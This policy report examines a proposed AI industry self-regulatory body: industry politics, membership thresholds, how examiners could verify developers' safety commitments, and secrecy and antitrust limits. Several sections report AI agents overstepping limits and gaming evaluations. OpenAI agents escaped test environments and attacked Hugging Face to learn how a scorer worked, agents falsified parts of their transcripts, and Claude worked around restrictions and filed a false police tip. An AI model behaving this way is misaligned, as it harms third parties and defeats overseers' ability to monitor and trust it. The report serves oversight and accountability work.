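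AI also lacks an equivalent of the NRC, which licenses every commercial reactor and keeps its own inspectors at the plants. The nearest candidate is CAISI, which the government has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models but doesn't license them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that CAISSI staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. A developer that ignored its peers would have less to fear from CAISSI than Philadelphia Electric had from the NRC.

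### The companies that objected

The industry's disagreements have already affected what kind of body it might get. When Trump telephoned Mark Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August, Zuckerberg raised objections to the national AI regulator that the White House was considering. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that he didn't ask Trump to abandon the plan, but wanted the regulator's appointees to share the president's light-touch approach. The White House was then considering a FINRA-style body and a voluntary ratings scheme like Hollywood's. Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the industry would have run either one.

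By mid-September, reports described broader and firmer opposition. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk had each met Trump in recent weeks to object. A Korean summary of that story, *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), reported that they feared the body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and preferred to keep the existing rules. Another Korean summary, *젠슨황·저커버그·머스크, 트럼프 설득해 AI규제기구 무산* (권, 2026), credits them with stopping it.

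The three executives may not have been solely responsible. 정 also describes a split inside the White House, with Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, in favour of more oversight and David Sacks against it. Trump worried that slowing AI development would help China. Still, the executives spoke privately with the president about a regulator that would have affected their companies, an opportunity few FINRA members could expect. This is the best available evidence that a few powerful companies can weaken such a body, even before they join it.

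Musk's position is less clear than Zuckerberg's. He praised Hassabis's proposal in July and supported a slowdown in September, yet he reportedly opposed the body that might have verified compliance with one. These positions are consistent if he objects mainly to his competitors running that body.

That objection has some merit. SAFA's three founders are the companies he, Zuckerberg and Huang had warned about, and the founders have not decided who else can join. But the objectors helped bring this about by opposing a plan for a public-private body, in which a government supervisor could have protected Meta and xAI from rules that favoured the founders.

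Zuckerberg then helped shape the alternative. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that the September accord grew out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Huang helped gather support for it. Meta, xAI and Nvidia could sign the resulting agreement alongside the three companies planning SAFA, and it contained no penalties.

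| Company | Reported position on an industry body | September accord | Place in the SAFA plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | In favour, though Anthropic also wants a federal agency | Signed | Founders |
| Meta | Zuckerberg objected | Signed; Zuckerberg drafted it | Membership undecided; its models are not expected in the first round of assessments |
| xAI | Musk praised Hassabis's plan in July, then reportedly objected | Signed | Undecided |
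| Nvidia | Huang objected | Signed | Undecided |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella endorsed Hassabis's plan | Did not sign | Undecided |
| Amazon | None reported | Did not sign | Undecided |

Unless membership is compulsory, a self-regulatory body has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The accord got six signatures because it required little. SAFA could require more, but the most reluctant developers might then stay out and go unexamined.

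### Chinese and open-weight developers

American law can't easily compel a developer in China to accept an examiner, and Thomas wouldn't let Chinese companies join. The examinations would include classified work on cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which foreign nationals can't get security clearance. He also doubts that Congress would let a Chinese company vote on rules for models in the United States. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules for the American market without a say in them, as foreign companies do when they list their shares on a US exchange.

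His ban on American cloud companies offering uncertified foreign models would enforce this for closed-weight models. For open-weight models, which have no single provider, the government supervisor would keep a register of cleared models and test them at public expense. A company deploying one would have to attest, under penalty, that it hadn't retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

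Thomas expects this to work better for businesses than for individuals, and he argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That may be true of accidents, but it is less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because someone planning an attack could download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers without signing anything. The system would also depend on the big cloud providers, and two of the biggest, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the accord.

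The nuclear industry extended peer inspection across borders after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Operators from around the world, including the Soviet Union, founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which adopted many of INPO's methods. A Chinese AI company might find a visit from fellow engineers easier to accept than an American regulator's demands. But the reactor operators who shared ways to prevent accidents rarely competed with one another, while Chinese and American AI developers compete directly, and both governments treat the developers' models as strategically important.

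Google and Thomas hope that countries will eventually test their own companies' models and recognize each other's approvals. That would spare Chinese developers an American inspection, but the United States and China would have to trust each other's tests. An American industry body that couldn't convince Americans that its members were keeping their promises would have little chance of convincing the Chinese government.

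### Where to draw the line

The membership threshold determines how few members the body has. A dangerous model may escape examination if the threshold is too high, while small companies that pose little risk may be burdened if it is too low. Incumbents could also use it to hinder new competitors, which some critics of SAFA fear, according to 李. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues more broadly that big companies have no need to capture AI regulation because they write it.

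Thomas replies that the cost of taking part would be tiny compared with the cost of computing power for a frontier model. He would include start-ups developing frontier models so that someone represents their interests when the body writes its rules. The supervisor could also bring in individual companies that had clearly organized themselves to avoid joining.

A rough calculation supports him, with some qualifications. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40% of peak speed performs around 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Reaching his threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Ten compliance engineers at his benchmark of $1 million each would add about 7% to that cost in a year. A company spending billions would hardly notice, but a start-up with just enough money for one large training run might. Newer chips also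 do more work per dollar, so if the threshold stayed at 10²⁶, companies just above it would spend less on computing each year but about the same on compliance.

Delay could be a bigger burden than salaries. If testing delays a release by a month, Google still has its advertising business, but a start-up may be spending its investors' money with nothing new to sell. Under Thomas's July plan, companies below the threshold would also pay the levy on computing power, so they would help fund the body without voting on its rules.

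The evidence from securities regulation on how self-regulation affects small firms is ambiguous. FINRA had about 5,000 members when it began in 2007 and has since lost more than a third of them. Compliance costs probably drove some out, but the financial crisis and mergers also reduced membership, and many advisers moved to firms outside FINRA's jurisdiction. Most of the remaining members are small firms.

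Another option is to exempt smaller companies. Under the financial tests in Anthropic's June framework, a start-up could train a very large model without falling under the rules. That protects new entrants, but a company's revenue is a poor guide to whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled more expensive American models, so a developer doesn't need the largest budget to reach the frontier. A capability test would track the danger better than revenue or budget, but someone would have to test a model before knowing whether its developer belonged in the body.

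Voluntary standards can also become a barrier for smaller firms. SAFA's would be voluntary, according to 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*. Hollywood's ratings are voluntary too, but many cinemas won't show an unrated film, and independent film-makers have long complained that the raters are more lenient with the big studios' films. If cloud providers or large customers insisted on SAFA's approval, a start-up might have to seek it from a body its competitors had founded.

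Joseph Hoefer, writing in the Washington Examiner, would limit any federal SRO to developers of frontier models, leaving out start-ups that build on someone else's model and researchers who experiment with open ones. He would also end any compulsory scheme after five years unless Congress voted to renew it, so the body would have to show it had improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest developers. The deadline would give excluded companies a regular chance to object, but it would also give the largest members a chance to try to get rid of an examiner who had been too strict.

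## What an examiner could see and measure inside an AI developer

An examiner who visits a broker knows in advance which records to ask for. The SEC requires brokers to keep a daily list of purchases and sales, a ticket for each customer order and a ledger for each account, generally for three to six years. If a broker's books show a sale of 500 shares at $20, the exchange, the clearing house, the buyer's broker and the customer should have matching records. Those outside records only help if someone checks them. Bernard Madoff invented trades for years, and the SEC's inspector general later found that its staff had never verified the trades with an independent party. They could have done so at any time, and it would probably have exposed him quickly.

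No American rule specifies in similar detail what an AI developer must record about a safety test, and outsiders have few records of their own to compare with the developer's. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented but usually not which tests the customer ran on them. Outside records are most useful after something has gone wrong. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in by OpenAI's agents three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert that led the company to those agents.

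### Which promises an examiner can check

Some commitments depend on a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a company let outsiders test a model before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI answered that it had, and named the American and British AI safety institutes and three private testers. It had given testers of its o3 model early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the final candidates for launch. An examiner could confirm this with a few phone calls. But a yes-or-no answer wouldn't show whether a tester had the model for an afternoon or a month.

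Other commitments describe procedures that should leave records. A developer might promise to run a particular test on the version it releases, restrict who can copy the model's weights, or have a named officer approve each launch. By checking these records, an examiner can catch mistakes that readers of a published report would probably miss. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research, and noticed that the company's summary of a survey of staff who used the model had counted one missing answer as a "no".

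The hardest commitments to check are those that depend on judgement, such as a promise to release a model only if the risk is acceptable. METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk was very low, partly because of its own later tests, but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to show this. An examiner could reasonably have criticized Anthropic's reasoning without objecting to the release.

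Examiners can have a developer's figures and still need to use judgement. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below twofold, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Access to the private figures showed that the call was close, but did not settle whether Anthropic had got it wrong.

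Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the talk about verification is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. She wants outsiders to investigate these questions as scientists would and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other researchers can judge the evaluators too.

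She is probably right about loss of control, but an examiner doesn't need to solve that problem to find out whether a developer ran a biology test it had promised. The danger is that a self-regulatory organization would certify the promises it could check, and the public would take the certificate as proof that the model was safe.

### One commitment, step by step

Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help an untrained person make a known biological weapon. If a model scores above a threshold, the developer must run a classifier on all public use of it, which is a separate program that screens questions and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The developer reports that a new model crossed the threshold and that the classifier is running. Three months after the release, an examiner arrives to check.

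The examiner begins with the documents, including the safety framework, the test plan and the memo approving the release. She needs the version of the framework that was in force on the day of the release, because the developer may have revised it since. She also has to look for gaps in the wording. If "release" excludes experimental versions, customers may have used the model for weeks before the framework's commitments applied. Google and its critics disagreed about the meaning of that word in 2025.

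The logs should show that the developer tested the same model it released. An examiner can check this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files, if the developer kept the tested copy. She also needs the test settings, including how many attempts the model had at each question, which tools it could use, and whether the developer had disabled its refusals. A model tested with one attempt and no internet search may look much safer than it is. Finally, she needs a record of every run. If the developer ran the test five times and kept only the lowest score, the remaining log would be accurate but misleading.

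The model can also tamper with the evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the evaluated transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the falsification the investigators saw was on a small scale, but an examiner can't assume that a log is accurate just because no employee has altered it. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

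Interviews can reveal who saw the test score, whether anyone asked for more tests and who decided to go ahead. Time on site also helps an examiner correct mistakes. METR's investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, meant a stage of a project. They learned it was an agent's name only on their third visit to OpenAI. But employees may have forgotten what happened or left the company, or they may be afraid to talk. FINRA can bar a broker's employee who refuses to testify, but an examiner of AI developers without that power would hear only from people willing to speak.

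The examiner can then repeat some of the tests on the model that customers use, adding questions the developer has never seen. Scores vary between runs, so a small difference from the original scores would prove little, but a large one would need an explanation. One possible explanation is that the examiner is better at getting answers out of the model.

Repeating a test can be dangerous. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that during a cyber evaluation with internet access, its agents had taken sustained action against real people. The Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls and resumed most testing around the end of September. An SRO that ran its own tests would need similar controls.

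Models may also behave differently in a test than they do with customers. In July, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted. A good test result may still be accurate, but an examiner can't be sure that a model will behave as well when it doesn't expect to be graded.

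The examiner should test the classifier separately by sending requests it ought to block through every route customers use, including the app, the developer's programming interface and other companies' cloud services. A security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month classifier gap affecting chemical and biological risks and revised its earlier assessment. Company documents couldn't have revealed a gap the company didn't know about, but regular test requests might have, depending on where the gap was.

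Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by the report as a whole, provided that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". An examiner would be useful for checking that assumption.

The examiner should report separately on whether the developer ran the promised test, whether the test was good enough to reveal the danger, and whether the classifier worked. If the developer no longer has the tested version or its logs, she may be unable to establish whether it complied. The self-regulatory body should then treat the missing records as a violation in their own right, as securities regulators do. Otherwise developers would have an incentive to lose bad results.

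### How much access each question needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors will miss too much if they can only send a model questions and read its answers. With access to the model's internals, auditors can attack it more effectively, study how it reaches an answer and retrain it. They can also examine how the company built the model and choose better tests if they have access to its documents, code, data and internal test results.

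| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | That the model can do something dangerous, or that a safeguard fails | Abilities the tester did not manage to draw out; whether the developer followed its procedures |
| Model internals | Whether retraining reveals further abilities; sometimes why the model gave an answer | Whether the developer ran the promised tests and who saw the results |
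| Documents alone | Whether the developer's conclusion follows from the evidence it presents | Whether that evidence is accurate and complete |
| Documents, logs and staff | Whether the developer followed its procedures and who made the decisions | Events nobody recorded; anything the developer declines to show |

Developers are most used to letting outsiders question a model. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage that compared it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. In a pilot project early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further by giving METR access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, this included the models' raw chains of thought, the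 text in which they reason before answering.

Reviews of documents vary just as much. METR (2026) had an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for a review it published in March. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but requested only minor changes. Reviewers with just one document would struggle to discover that the company had left something out.

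An examiner can gain more access to a company without gaining more access to its models. Between August and October, METR saw Anthropic's internal training metrics and spoke to its researchers, but it neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It could learn a lot about how the company worked, but it relied on Anthropic for the models' scores. An examiner checking the biology commitment would need access to both the company and its models.

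In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider how an outsider could check whether a developer had followed its own framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people outside the company, but warn of security risks, costs and damage to the developer's reputation. They suggest approaches that range from minimalist to comprehensive. A minimalist review could settle many of the yes-or-no facts, though it probably couldn't show that the biology test in the example was any good.

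Investigating an incident requires more access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a more thorough investigation, investigators would remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changed. That would be a research project, which an SRO couldn't do for every release.

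### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei promised in September to let such evaluators into Anthropic to check its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving METR this access. The company wants to bring evaluators' understanding of its systems closer to its own.

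Six METR employees have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

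Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison fails because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The objection about authority is the strongest, since a bank can't remove its examiners. Staffing is less obviously a problem, because although six people can't watch every test, even a well-staffed SRO might have only about ten at each company.

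METR's most detailed findings so far come from an assessment that ran from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before the October announcement. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR received more access than it had expected. Most of METR's assessment team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The main benchmark analysis gave an estimate of 1.9 times, but other assumptions about task difficulty produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

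Staff estimates were even less precise. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated, on average, that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher can prepare an experiment in an afternoon and still have to wait for a training run.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence its evaluators saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of what they found most informative. The assessment is good evidence that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer and reach conclusions that differ from the company's, but weaker evidence that they can verify compliance, because METR was measuring the speed of research. METR would have needed different records to find out whether Anthropic had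 run each promised test or kept its classifiers working.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which builds tools for examining how AI systems behave), and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The arrangement was only a few weeks old in early December. Four assessors should bring a wider range of skills, but a problem could still fall outside all of their scopes.

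### What an examiner might have found at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident is a useful test because outsiders now know a good deal about what happened inside OpenAI. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well agents can exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents looked for ways to cheat. They quickly worked out how to produce the answers, but believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

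| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Months before the incident | Two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing |
| May | Agents used Artifactory, a store of software packages, to send one another messages |
| Early July | Agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage |
| 8–13 July | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files; about 700 joined the attack |
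| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19–21 July | An internal tool raised an alert, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and took responsibility |

An examiner who could speak privately to safety staff might have learned of the emailed warnings before the attack. The two employees spoke to the New York Times without authorization, according to the report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), so they might also have answered an examiner's questions.

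The earlier incidents would also have been worth investigating. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But these signals look clearer in hindsight. An examiner reading a list of technical problems in early July might have taken the Artifactory outage for an ordinary software failure.

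An examiner would have had a better chance of finding the missing safeguard than of predicting the attack. OpenAI had turned off some protections so that the tests would measure what the models could do. It concludes in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have classified the incident as unsafe. An examiner could have discovered the weakness by asking what was monitoring the agents while those guardrails were off.

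She might not have been able to call it a breach, however. Safety frameworks mostly concern dangerous capabilities and the protections a model needs before release. If OpenAI had made no specific promise about monitoring agents during tests, an examiner who checked only written commitments might have found the company compliant in June. She would have needed the authority to report a serious weakness that broke no rule. An annual audit could also have missed the whole episode, since only about two months passed between the first known messages in May and the attack.

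The outside investigation that followed shows how the scope of an inquiry affects its findings. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May messages, and also excluded its own response. When the team noted gaps in the data after the early visits, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a larger set of transcripts, which is a good sign, though some of the agents' communications were still missing. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

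They investigated mainly what the agents did and why. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that investigators should concentrate on how a company designed the test environment and what its managers decided. They warn that an investigation may otherwise help the company build its defence. The emails support their argument. METR's work explains the attack in great detail, but the public learned from reporters that executives had received a warning.

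### What an examiner might have found at Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents were less dramatic but may have been harder to detect. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), the company reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

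In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

An examiner probably would not have found that one tip among all the records of Claude's activity. But she could have asked for a list of evaluations with live internet access, then asked whether each one let Claude submit forms and who reviewed what it sent. Those are mostly yes-or-no questions. If nobody was reviewing the submissions promptly, she could have reported the weakness before Claude contacted the police.

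METR was already studying Anthropic's internal data in August and September, but its assessment concerned the speed of research. So the episode isn't evidence that embedded assessors would have missed the problem. It does suggest that something can go wrong at a developer while capable outsiders are there studying a different question. An SRO's examiners would need a remit broad enough to investigate matters that neither they nor the company had expected.

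### Practices that still lack standards

Even a well-informed examiner needs a standard to judge a developer against. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute warned that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. It was especially concerned about risks that emerge while a company is still developing a model. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes these as gaps in the cycle of training and evaluation. Rules that apply only at release would miss these risks.

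The Institute wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements. Its own incident in August suggests some questions those standards would have to answer. Before resuming its riskiest tests, it had to decide how much internet access to give agents, how to monitor them in real time and how to redesign the tests. If an expert government tester was still working this out in September, an SRO could not have taken a reliable rule from an existing manual.

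British MPs also see gaps in the law. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and controls on training and internal use. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had already called for safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and mechanisms to ensure compliance in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They considered industry self-regulation an important first step but probably not enough on its own.

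Some commitments may also become harder to check as models improve. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Models already score so highly on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research that the tests no longer distinguish between them. If a safety framework uses such a test as its threshold, every new model will cross it, and the developer will have to use judgement instead. An examiner who could check a commitment against a test score in 2025 might have to rely on expert opinion by 2027.

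Record-keeping is probably the best subject for an SRO's first rule, because its members wouldn't have to agree on how safe is safe enough. The rule could require them to keep a fingerprint of every model they test, record every run, including abandoned ones, and store the logs where the model can't alter them. Each developer could also send the SRO a fingerprint of its logs every day. The examiner would then notice if a developer rewrote an old log, although the developer could still leave out a run. The examiner might catch some omissions by comparing the logs with the computing power the developer had rented, but that would be harder at a company like Google, which owns its computers.

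## Commercial secrecy and antitrust limits on cooperation between rivals

An examiner needs logs, test settings and launch memos, which are also the documents a competitor would most like to read. A government examiner would read them too, but an SRO's examiner would work for an organization run partly by the developer's competitors. American antitrust law also restricts what competitors may tell one another, what they may agree to delay and how they may punish a company that breaks their rules.

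### What a developer has to protect

A model's weights are probably a developer's most valuable secret, since a thief with a copy could run the model without its safeguards. But they are fairly easy to keep from an examiner, who can test the model on the developer's own computers without a copy. Training methods are harder to protect because a useful one may fit in a sentence. An examiner who reads that a developer spent four months on a technique that failed will still know, after returning every document, that a competitor should skip that technique.

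Information about unreleased capabilities and launch dates loses its value within months, but it matters a lot until then. If OpenAI learned that Google would launch a better coding model in three weeks, it could cut its prices first or hurry its own launch. An examiner who checks whether a developer ran its tests before a release will usually know the date and the scores.

Government examiners can also leak secrets, and hackers can steal from them. But no competitor helps run their agency, and the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work, while the staff of a private association aren't covered. If Meta joined SAFA, it would be showing its unreleased models to an organization founded by three of its main competitors. Some developers may still prefer SAFA to the government. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's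 models offline in June, they might worry more about how the administration would use a bad test result than about how a competitor would.

Independent auditors who work for several developers would also carry secrets from one to the next. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, warning that the bill's audits and data sharing could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk.

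### Examiners on loan

Borrowing examiners from members, as the nuclear utilities do, would put secrets at greater risk in AI than in nuclear power. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic would go back to work with a good idea of what Anthropic planned to release. Thomas wants members to lend staff only to the committees that draft rules. Full-time enforcement staff, separate from the people who design the tests, would examine developers and report to the SRO's board. He expects these staff to become loyal to the SRO and not to any one developer.

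This keeps borrowed engineers away from other companies' logs, but those who help write a secret test will still know how to train a model to pass it. The committees could decide which dangers to test for and leave permanent staff to write the questions, though the SRO would then lose some of the expertise it borrowed the engineers for.

An SRO may also be liable for what borrowed staff do. In the 1970s, people from a leading maker of boiler safety devices helped run a committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. They used their positions to obtain an official letter suggesting that a competitor's device was unsafe, and their company's salesmen showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, even though the society had gained nothing from the scheme.

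### The price of confidentiality

Confidentiality agreements are inexpensive, but they are hard to enforce when the secret is an idea. If a former examiner joins a developer that later changes its training method, it may be impossible to prove where the new method came from.

A cooling-off period would stop examiners from going straight to work for another developer. It would also make them harder to hire, because they would be temporarily barred from most of the employers who want their skills. The SRO could pay them to wait. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year, an examiner who worked for two years and then took a year's paid leave would cost $1.5 million for each year of work. California, home to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also refuses to enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, so a private body might need a statute to enforce the rule.

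Neither measure would stop someone suing a developer from subpoenaing the examiner's files. A judge can limit who reads them, but the developer can't count on that when it decides how much to write down.

METR's staff at Anthropic use company equipment, which helps keep documents inside the company's systems. But a company that controls an examiner's computer can see which files she opens and work out what she suspects. The arrangement also makes it hard for her to compare different developers' logs, which might be the best way to notice that one company's test was unusually easy.

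Some results are too dangerous for an ordinary examiner to see, such as a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen more contagious. The government also treats nuclear weapons design information as classified, even if a private company produced it. Examiners who handle such results would need security clearances, which can take many months and would rule out the foreign nationals who do much of the research at AI companies. Thomas cites the SEC's lack of a system for handling cleared work as a reason not to make it the supervisor. Clearances would also give the government some control over who examines developers, since it could refuse or revoke an examiner's clearance.

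### Trusting a verdict without its evidence

An examiner can also publish her conclusion and withhold the basis for it. The redaction terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed with their embedded assessors allow this. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, for example, included its estimate but left out most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Such a verdict still has some value. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, which makes it much more convincing than an evaluator that never disagreed. But a reader who doubts METR's judgement cannot check it.

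Shareholders can reasonably rely on an auditor's opinion without seeing the working papers behind it because a federal board inspects a sample of those papers, investors can sue a careless auditor, and a company that has invented its profits tends to run out of cash. Nobody may ever notice that an AI developer skipped a biology test, so it matters more that someone else can read the evaluator's papers. A second evaluator, chosen by neither the developer nor the first evaluator, could read the full report and say publicly whether the redactions changed its meaning.

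Somebody outside the company should also settle disputes over redactions, as judges do when they read a document in private before deciding whether to release it. An SRO couldn't use its industry panellists for this, because they would be reading a competitor's secrets. Many redactions could expire. A launch date doesn't need to be redacted after the launch, and a way around a safeguard is much less dangerous once the developer has fixed the flaw. Training methods might need protection for a year or two, while instructions for making a weapon should stay secret permanently.

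Secrecy about the standard is harder to justify. The administration completed its framework for testing frontier models in August but left it unpublished. If the government announced that a model had passed, outsiders wouldn't know what standard it had met. Test questions have to stay secret, but the government could publish the list of dangers it tests for and the rules for deciding when a model has failed.

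### What antitrust law restricts

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts condemn a few types, including agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. Customers and competitors who suffer losses can sue for three times the amount. State attorneys general can also sue, regardless of the federal government's position.

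Competitors can legally exchange some information. Sharing a warning about a new way past a model's safeguards is unlikely to cause trouble, but sharing launch dates might, especially in an industry with few companies. Until 2023, federal guidance on health care gave a rough idea of what was safe. Hospitals could generally share price and cost figures if an outsider collected them, the figures were at least three months old, and each published number combined data from at least five providers, none of which contributed more than a quarter of it. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the technology think tank ITIF asks the agencies to restore that protection as a baseline. A body with SAFA's three founders could not meet the five-company minimum. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants to restore a safe harbour for collaborators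 with a combined market share of up to 20%, which SAFA's founders would almost certainly exceed.

An examiner who learns every member's launch date but keeps them confidential creates much less risk than a committee whose members share their dates with each other. Thomas proposes a standing committee of safety officers from all the developers, with direct access to the SRO's board. It could spot a danger that several models share, but its members would regularly discuss unreleased products with competitors' employees. They would need a strict agenda and probably a lawyer present.

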